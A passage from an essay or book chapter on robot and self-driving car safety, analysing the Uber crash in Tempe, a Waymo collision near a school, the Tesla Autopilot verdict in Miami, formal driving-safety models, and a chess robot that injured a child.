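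Despite these misses, the combined method found more unsafe sequences than either guided or random simulation alone, with the same limit of 500 simulation runs. That many runs took about half an hour, which is little effort compared with rebuilding a robot cell. Huck and colleagues suggest reserving some of the runs for a search that doesn't depend on the logical model. The search that found the elbow accident did not use that model, which is a good reason to follow their suggestion.

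### The freezing robot

The main objection to planning for unexpected behaviour is that the robot may stop moving altogether. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the "freezing robot" problem in their study of mobile robots in crowds, where people's possible future positions can cover every route.

A single person can be enough to stop a robot that avoids everywhere the person could go. Suppose the robot plans one second ahead and has to pass someone in a corridor 3 metres wide. At up to 1.6 metres per second, the person could be anywhere in a circle 3.2 metres across after that second, which blocks the corridor. The robot waits, although there is plenty of room and the person would probably have kept to one side.

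Freezing is also a safety problem in a factory, because unnecessary stops tempt people to defeat the safeguard. DGUV warns of this effect with a cone-shaped detection zone, which would often detect people's legs first and stop the robot needlessly. A fixed arm is usually safe when it stops, but a car that stops in fast traffic creates a new danger.

A robot that can always stop in time doesn't need to prove that its whole route will stay clear, so it can check less far ahead. If stopping takes 0.4 seconds, the circle the person could reach in that time is only 1.28 metres across, which leaves room beside it in the corridor. This is why Althoff and Thumm's method checks only a short movement and a stop. The robot may still have to stop often in a crowd, but it can make progress whenever a gap opens.

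A robot can also slow down instead of stopping. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) describes a system that uses a camera and image-recognition software to find people and, in some versions, their individual body parts. When someone gets close, the robot slows to a speed at which contact would stay within the limits for force and pressure. In a screwdriving task, the system reduced cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology.

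The result comes from a feasibility study with few subjects and one task, and Bricher and Müller say the system is not certified for use. They measured the delay of each recognition program for five minutes to find its longest reaction time, but a longer delay could occur later. The software also has to recognize a person before it can protect them. A laser scanner can't distinguish a person from a cardboard box, which causes unnecessary stops, but it doesn't overlook someone because they are in an unusual posture.

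The response can also depend on what the person is doing. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, studied a British welding cell whose sensors triggered an emergency stop if someone approached the active welder or reached into the workbench while the machines were running. They designed a controller with milder options. If a person enters the area, it switches off the welder and lets the robot continue with speed and separation monitoring. The robot stops completely if the person gets close to the welding point. Work resumes once the person has left and completed the required confirmation or reset. This reduces the disruption when someone briefly takes a wrong step, but each extra mode adds code that could contain a mistake.

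The layout can also prevent some stops. In DGUV's virtual-reality study, people entered a spherical detection zone less often than a box-shaped one, partly because the box's corners stuck out into their path. A warning zone around the detection zone also reduced entries. Floor markings alone worked less well because people had trouble judging where the invisible zone was above the floor. The number of entries varied greatly from person to person, so a zone that one worker never enters may stop the robot repeatedly for another.

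Trautman and Krause instead proposed that a robot should predict how people will respond to its movements and plan a route expecting them to cooperate, because people get through crowds by making room for each other. They argued that better predictions of each individual would not solve the problem, since a dense crowd may have no free path even if the robot predicts everyone correctly. In later tests in a university cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues found that a robot that did not model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that did.

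Their reply is convincing for choosing a route, but it adds to the protocol a rule that people will step aside. Someone looking at a phone may not notice the robot, and a child may walk towards it out of curiosity. The robot can plan its route as if people will step aside, as long as a separate safety check makes it brake in time if someone doesn't.

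## A pedestrian whom a self-driving test car was not designed to expect

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber was travelling at 39 mph when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's automated driving system. Volvo had built in automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The car therefore relied on Uber's software to predict what people on the road would do, and on an operator in the driver's seat to take over if the software got it wrong.

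### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table lists the main steps from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
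|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
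| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The system reported no faults during the trip. It detected Herzberg early and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk across the road.

To predict an object's movement, the software first sorted it into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and gave it a typical goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

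Whenever the classification changed, Uber's software discarded the tracking history, and this happened repeatedly while Herzberg crossed. Each time, the software was left with a single position, from which it couldn't calculate any movement. If someone walks towards the car's lane at 1.5 metres per second, a three-second history contains 4.5 metres of steady sideways movement, and a program can easily use it to work out where the person will be next.

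According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which is slightly too simple. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk if it had continuously classified someone as a pedestrian and measured their speed. But it couldn't assign a pedestrian there the goal of crossing the road, so when its classification was unstable, it had no other basis for predicting that she would cross. Some misclassification is forgivable, because a person pushing a bicycle is an unusual shape. But an object moving steadily into the car's path is dangerous whatever it is, and the design made predicting that path depend on classifying the object correctly.

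### Uber had reason to expect her

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this on a closed course with motorized dummies. The company had therefore foreseen the behaviour, but its software did not adequately account for it. Prodomax was in a similar position, since its own safety measures showed that it had expected people to try to climb the wall that Wanda Holbrook climbed.

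The layout of the road also encouraged people to cross there. Brick paths in the shape of an X ran across the wide central strip, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away. Signs told pedestrians to use it. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on and added more signs.

Herzberg broke the law. In Arizona, pedestrians must give way to vehicles when crossing outside a crosswalk, and between two neighbouring junctions with traffic lights they may cross only at a marked crosswalk. But drivers must also take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road, including one who is crossing illegally. Uber's software reflected the rules for pedestrians much better than it reflected this duty of drivers.

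The NTSB found a level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood that strongly indicates impairment. The agency couldn't determine whether she had failed to notice the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. A designer doesn't need to know which, because the car has to slow down in all three cases.

### A second without braking

The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but still didn't brake. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of the car's maximum on that road, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second to give itself time to check whether the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

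After the delay, the system would brake only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. If it couldn't, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Uber delayed braking because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. That concern was legitimate. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. But the concern doesn't justify the decision not to brake hard once a collision was unavoidable, because by then the system had already waited a second and still detected the hazard.

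The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. Without the delay, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, because Uber's limits let the system increase the braking only gradually. After the crash, Uber adopted a limit on this increase that is four times higher. With that limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Immediately braking as hard as the car physically could would have cut it to roughly 10 mph or less.

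These rough estimates agree with a simulation of Volvo's own emergency brake. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo specified pedestrian detection. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, re-created the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the same model of car either stopped in time or slowed a lot.

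Volvo and Uber had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority. It also removed the one-second delay, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and enabled the software to predict that pedestrians might cross the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. The company resumed testing at no more than 25 mph, so its report that false alarms had not increased is little evidence of how often they would occur at 45 mph.

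### The operator's protocol

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, also broke a protocol. Uber required operators to watch the road, keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and leave their phones alone. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

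Uber's design could cope with either violation alone. An attentive operator could brake for a pedestrian who crossed in the wrong place, and an operator could look at a phone without causing a crash as long as everyone else behaved as the software predicted. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so she had plenty of experience of the car driving it without incident.

While the car was moving on public roads that night, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone. She was the only person who could compensate for the software, and an engineer would reject an emergency brake that was unavailable that often. If a pedestrian had stepped out at a random moment, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that she wasn't watching the road.

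This kind of inattention was foreseeable too. The NTSB describes research on "automation complacency", in which people supervising an automated system monitor it less and less carefully. The problem gets worse as the system improves, because supervisors who rarely see a failure stop looking for one. Uber also had direct evidence of inattention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it checked its in-car videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. It fired nine and retrained the others.

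About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The second operator's main job was to record unusual events, and a new tablet made it easier for one person to do this alone. But having a second operator in the car also made it harder for the person in the driver's seat to watch television. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

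### Who was held responsible

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car.

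The NTSB's ranking is debatable, because an attentive operator and the software that Uber introduced within a year would each probably have prevented Herzberg's death. Calling the operator's inattention the cause and Uber's failings a contribution repeats the emphasis of the first NIOSH reports on the 1984 robot death, which put the victim's behaviour ahead of the layout. In the NTSB's defence, its findings deal with Uber at length, and the agency doesn't assign legal blame. US law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

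Only Vasquez was prosecuted. In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the Arizona prosecutor who reviewed the case, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on undisclosed terms less than two weeks after the crash, so no court decided whether the car's design was defective.

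The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The term only partly fits Vasquez, who had a clear duty and ignored it for much of the trip. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, had taken away the colleague who helped, and had programmed the car to wait for her without telling her. Other companies have little reason to avoid that arrangement, because a settlement is a business cost and the person convicted was an employee.

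### Putting the assumptions in writing

Uber's assumptions about pedestrians were scattered through its software. Several engineers have argued that developers should state such assumptions openly, so that others can check them.

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of formal rules called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). They argued that no car can guarantee it will never be in a collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it. A car can, however, guarantee that it won't cause one. RSS therefore defines careful driving in five rules:

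- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
- Be careful where your view is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Each rule needs numbers. For the first one, RSS calculates the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

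The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking that is reasonable to expect. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the front car at 8.

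| | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before it brakes | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.3 m |
| Rear car, while braking | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Front car, while braking | 20² / (2 × 8) | 25.0 m |
| Safe gap | 10.3 + 55.1 − 25.0 | 40.4 m |

If the front car has unusually good brakes and slows at 10 metres per second squared, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. The rear car kept the gap that the rule required, but that gap is 5 metres too short. If the rear car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it will hit the front car at about 14 mph.

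The developer could avoid this by assuming harder braking, which would increase the gap to 45.4 metres. But other drivers will move into a gap that size and the car will have to drop back again, which is a mild version of the freezing robot problem. In 2019, Philip Koopman and colleagues pointed out that braking depends on tyres, slopes and the road surface, so a gap that is safe on a dry road may be too short if the rear car is on ice.

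IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, built on this idea in IEEE 2846 (2022). Intel, which owned Mobileye, had offered RSS as a starting point for the standard. IEEE 2846 lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model for automated driving should make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how fast they may move, how hard they may brake, how sharply they may change direction and how long they take to react.

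The standard doesn't prescribe values, so one company can assume that pedestrians walk and another that they run, and both can follow it. But it lets a regulator ask each company for its figures and compare them. If Uber had been required to record a maximum speed of zero for unidentified objects in the road, someone might well have objected.

Neither RSS nor IEEE 2846 would have been enough on its own in Tempe, because both depend on the car having roughly correct information about its surroundings. If the car mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, a rule about how cyclists may behave helps only if it accounts for a cyclist turning and crossing the road.

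### Blameless cars that hit people

RSS is criticized mainly because it allows a car to hit someone and still be blameless. In the example with the two cars, the passengers are injured whether or not the rear car followed the rules. The people most likely to break the rules of the road include those least able to follow them, such as small children, people with dementia and people as impaired as Herzberg was. These people bear the risk if developers aim only to avoid blame.

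Defenders of RSS can fairly answer that its fifth rule requires a car to avoid a crash even if the other person caused the danger. Uber's policy of not braking hard once a collision was unavoidable was worse than anything in RSS. But the fifth rule applies only once there is a danger to respond to. Before then, the speed the car should travel at depends on the fourth rule and on what the developer assumes about people the car can't see.

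At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a nine-year-old girl who was crossing the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo car, and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. She had minor injuries.

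NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened an inquiry by the US road safety regulator five days after the collision, says instead that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's version is probably more accurate because it draws on video from the car and a school camera. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police said she had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

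She had therefore broken the same kind of rule as Herzberg, but this car reacted very differently. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Using a model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The car evidently reacted fast, and the comparison reflects that. But the modeled human driver is "in this same situation", which presumably means driving at the same 17 mph. A careful driver who saw a queue of parents' cars outside a school at drop-off time might have been going slower.

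With the same braking, the Waymo car would have stopped before it reached the girl if it had started at 15.9 mph or less instead of 17 mph. Such braking over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253, and 15.9² is about 253. The speed limit where she was hit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. If the car had stayed at 15 mph for another few seconds, it would probably not have touched her.

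But no moving car can avoid every child who runs out. If the girl had come out one metre closer to the car, even a car going 15 mph would have hit her at about 7 mph, assuming hard braking on a dry road. The developer still has to make assumptions about how close a hidden child might be and how fast the child might run, and both should be pessimistic near a school at half past eight.

This is more or less what the regulator is investigating. NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the school and the children nearby, a stricter test than whether it obeyed the speed limit or had the right of way. It has also asked Waymo how it identifies school zones and decides which speed limit applies in them. NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause in its March account. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*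 (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal on 9 November 2026, mentioned NHTSA's inquiry but gave no outcome.

The new investigation in that report concerns Waymo cars that broke the rules themselves. Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and children cross in front of it expecting them to stop. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had driven past such buses, and said it had finished updating the software the month before. The regulator says most of the incidents it is now examining happened after the update. In one of the 19 violations recorded by the school district in Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

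## A driver who looked away from the road with Autopilot on

No court decided whether Uber's test car was defective, but in 2025 a Miami jury considered a similar question about a car that Tesla had sold to an ordinary motorist. The driver admitted he hadn't been watching the road, yet the jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

### The crash

George McGee bought a 2019 Tesla Model S to help with his 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo in Florida, which he made two or three times a week. The car's Autopilot combined Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead. The industry classes this as Level 2 automation, which means the driver must supervise it constantly.

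Most of the facts in *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) are undisputed. On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving in the dark on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road where people often walk or park at the side. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. A dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

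The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the collision, with only a visual alert. The car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe. The Tahoe then struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

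McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that an attentive driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away. The car took 11 seconds to cover those 1,000 feet at 62 mph, and an alert driver could have stopped in about a third of that distance.

### What the plaintiffs said was wrong

Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of their claims before the trial but let them argue that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. Under one of Florida's tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect when used in an intended or foreseeable way, which includes foreseeable misuse. In Michigan, unforeseeable misuse is instead a defence that can bar the whole claim.

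One design claim was about where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla said in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, which have no junctions or stop signs. But drivers could switch it on almost anywhere, including on Card Sound Road. The car had data on its location and the type of road, which it used to apply the 45 mph limit. Tesla did enforce some other conditions, blocking Autosteer when a door was open or the seatbelt was unfastened.

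Another claim was that Autopilot monitored attention poorly. It measured the turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel. If it detected no hands, it warned the driver, and after repeated warnings it switched off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot back on. This took him 2.5 minutes on average, compared with the 12 minutes that people needed to defeat a safeguard in DGUV's 2006 study. When he crashed, he had already had one strikeout that day and was one warning away from another.

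Hands on the wheel are also weak evidence that a driver is paying attention. According to Tesla's data, McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, but he was looking for his phone for part of that time. The light curtain on Press Number 25 had a similar blind spot.

The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have warned McGee or braked once it detected the Tahoe, and that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Tesla claimed in one video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that within about a year, a human who intervened would make driving less safe.

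There was little evidence that these statements influenced McGee. Nobody showed that he had seen the video, and he said that Musk's claims hadn't affected his decision to buy the car. He also testified that he was responsible for stopping at signs. But he had probably watched videos of people driving Teslas without their hands on the wheel, and he believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car. A driver can know the general rule and still misjudge a particular danger, as the 1984 robot operator probably did with the steel pole.

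### Tesla's answer

After the trial, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had exceeded the speed limit, pressed the accelerator, and run a stop sign where he had stopped dozens of times. Tesla said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that nobody would expect a car to stop while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

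Tesla had a good answer to the claim about braking. It said that emergency braking systems of the time reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, while the Tahoe was off the road and side-on. The car had detected the Tahoe in a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and couldn't control the brakes. Braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms, which Uber had also worried about. The plaintiffs didn't name any 2019 car that would have stopped.

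But the argument doesn't apply to the other two design claims. If a car keeps the driver's eyes on the road, either by not steering itself on unsuitable roads or by detecting when the driver looks away, it doesn't need to stop by itself.

Tesla defended those choices by pointing to the rest of the industry. It said that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, but only four cars monitored the driver with a camera. Only the Cadillac CT6 used geofencing, which restricts a feature to approved roads, and Tesla said the CT6 was different because it allowed hands-free driving. Florida law requires juries to judge a product by the "state of the art" when the manufacturer made it. However, the statute defines this by scientific and technical knowledge. Tesla's figures mainly show how common these features were, and the Cadillac showed that the knowledge existed.

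The causation argument is stronger. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, conceded that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. But without Autosteer, a driver who looks down soon drifts out of the lane, which gives him a reason to look up again. Autopilot removed that reason, so it could plausibly have contributed to the crash, though nobody could prove that it did.

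Tesla also argued that any safety feature, even a seatbelt, may embolden a few reckless drivers. The comparison is weak because Autopilot, unlike a seatbelt, takes over part of the driving and leaves the driver to supervise. People supervise badly even when it is their job, as Uber's test operator did.

### The verdict in numbers

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, an article by the US law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million.

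| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fault | 67% | 33% |
| Share of the parents' $59 million | $39.53 million | $19.47 million |
| Share of Angulo's $70 million | $46.90 million | $23.10 million |
| Compensatory damages | $86.43 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | None | $200 million |
| Total | $86.43 million | $242.57 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant, so his column shows what they could not collect from Tesla, not what he paid.

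Tesla's 33% share of the fault reduced the compensatory damages it owed but not the punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than make up for a loss. To award punitive damages, the jury had to find "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence by Tesla, and then choose an amount large enough to punish a company of its size. If the jury had put Tesla's fault at 10% and left the punitive damages unchanged, Tesla would still have owed $212.9 million, 12% less than it did.

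The $200 million in punitive damages is a poor measure of how bad the design was, because it is hard to know which conduct the jury was punishing. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said in a podcast that she thought the punitive damages were for covering up crash data. Tesla argued that Bloom had found no bad faith and that the evidence about the data had prejudiced the jury. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations over the data in October 2025, after the verdict.

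The result also depended on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, while the victims in this case were bystanders. If McGee himself had suffered $10 million in losses and sued Tesla, with the same division of fault, he would have received $3.3 million in compensation in a state that only reduces damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault. In most states he would have received nothing, because they bar recovery by a plaintiff who bears most of the fault.

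That difference matters for design because a driver can read the manual and agree to supervise the car, but someone standing beside a parked car hasn't made any such agreement.

### Why a 2023 jury sided with Tesla

In October 2023, a jury in Riverside, California, sided with Tesla in the first US trial over a death that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. Micah Lee's Model 3 had suddenly left a highway at 65 mph in 2019 and hit a palm tree, killing Lee and seriously injuring two passengers, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management. Tesla said Lee had drunk alcohol before driving and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

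The two verdicts are compatible because the juries answered different questions. In Riverside, the jury had to decide only whether a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from the car's intended design, had affected the steering. A car built exactly as intended can still have a design that invites misuse. In Miami, Bloom had dismissed the manufacturing defect claim, and the jury considered whether the design itself was unsafe.

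A later Marquette University Law School post, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, says the jury in the first fatal Autopilot trial "had no trouble" clearing Tesla. That is an exaggeration, because the Riverside jury reached its verdict on the fourth day of deliberations, by nine votes to three.

### The appeal

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the Miami trial, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her as saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

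On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or limit them to three times the compensatory damages that Tesla owes. The limit would reduce the punitive damages to $127.71 million and the total to $170.28 million. Three times the jury's full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, more than the punitive award, so the limit would reduce the award only if the court based it on Tesla's share.

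Tesla had asked Bloom for a stricter limit, which would cap punitive damages at the amount of compensatory damages Tesla owes. Tesla would then owe $85.14 million in total, slightly less than McGee's share of the losses. Under either limit, the punitive damages would again depend on Tesla's percentage of fault.

Business groups also support Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that because Tesla provided one safety feature, the verdict punishes it for leaving out others, and that manufacturers will respond by offering fewer safety features. That could happen, but a company could also keep the feature and limit where it works, as Cadillac did.

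The objection to the punitive damages is more serious. The Washington Legal Foundation says in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Tesla relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on evidence that Tesla calls nearly identical. A federal court applying Florida law would need a good reason to decide differently. One possible reason is that Tesla recorded McGee's strikeouts and still let him reset the system each time.

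In August 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending, and no ruling has been reported since. Tesla has meanwhile settled similar cases before they reached a jury. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a confidential settlement over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. Tesla had also settled a case in June over a pedestrian's death.

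### What limits and monitoring would have changed

Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have had the most predictable effect. McGee would have had to steer on Card Sound Road whatever he believed about the car, and would probably have looked up more often. But careful drivers would also lose the feature on such roads, and Tesla argues that this would make them less safe.

Tesla could also have chosen a smaller restriction. McGee overrode the 45 mph limit by pressing the accelerator. The car warned him that the cruise control would not brake, but it left Autosteer on. This is a bad combination because a car that holds its lane feels as if it is driving itself. If Autosteer had switched off, with a loud warning, whenever a driver exceeded the limit for that kind of road, McGee would have had to choose between speed and help with the steering.

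A longer lockout would have targeted McGee's habit of resetting the system. Moore proposed a one-week lockout for each strikeout. Tesla objected that nobody can know whether McGee would have been locked out that day, because a different rule would have changed the timing of his earlier strikeouts. Bloom allowed Moore's opinion anyway, reasoning that McGee would either have become more careful in order to keep Autopilot or have lost it much of the time. McGee had already had a strikeout on that trip, so even a lockout lasting until the next morning would have kept Autopilot off at the junction. Tesla has since introduced a one-week suspension.

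A camera that watched the driver's eyes could have detected that McGee was looking down, which the steering wheel could not, but whether an alarm would have given him time to brake depends on when he looked down. Suppose the alarm sounded after 3 seconds. If he looked down 11 seconds before the junction, he would have had 8 seconds to react and brake, which is enough. If he looked down 4 seconds before, he would have had 1 second, and the car would still have hit the Tahoe at close to full speed. A camera would have helped more by detecting that he looked away on earlier drives, if the warnings led to a lockout he couldn't reset.

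These changes would have removed some of the help that made looking away seem safe, but none of them would have stopped McGee from using his phone while steering the car himself.

NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla responded with a recall, and Cummings thought the new rules would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot before the crash. But Tesla didn't restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes since the recall. We can't tell from that number whether the recall made drivers safer, because we don't know how far they had driven with Autopilot on.

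## A chess robot that broke a child's finger, and robots among untrained people

George McGee was an adult who had accepted responsibility for supervising his car. In July 2022, a chess robot in Moscow broke a seven-year-old boy's finger. The boy had made his move before the robot finished its own, and a chess official later said he had violated the safety rules.

A factory can choose, train and supervise the people who work near its robots, but nobody does that at a public event, in a shopping centre or in a home. Some of the robots companies are developing for such places also have to balance on two legs, learn their movements from examples and take spoken instructions from whoever is nearby.

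### A move made too early

The Moscow Chess Federation had rented the robot, a large mechanical arm, for the Moscow Open. FOX 9's *Russian chess robot breaks child's finger during Moscow match* (2022) reports that it was playing three games at once. BBC's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger during Moscow Open* describes a video in which the robot takes one of the boy's pieces, the boy makes his own move, and the robot grabs his finger. Four adults then struggled to free him, according to AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022). He played the last days of the tournament with his finger in a cast. PC Gamer's *A chess-playing robot broke a kid's finger* adds that his parents were reportedly contacting the local prosecutor's office.

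According to the International Business Times, Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Chess Federation of Russia, said there were "certain safety rules" and that the child had apparently broken them by not noticing he had to wait. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow federation, also said the boy had hurried, but Angelova and McCluskey (2022), in *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*, quote him as adding that "the operators overlooked some flaws".

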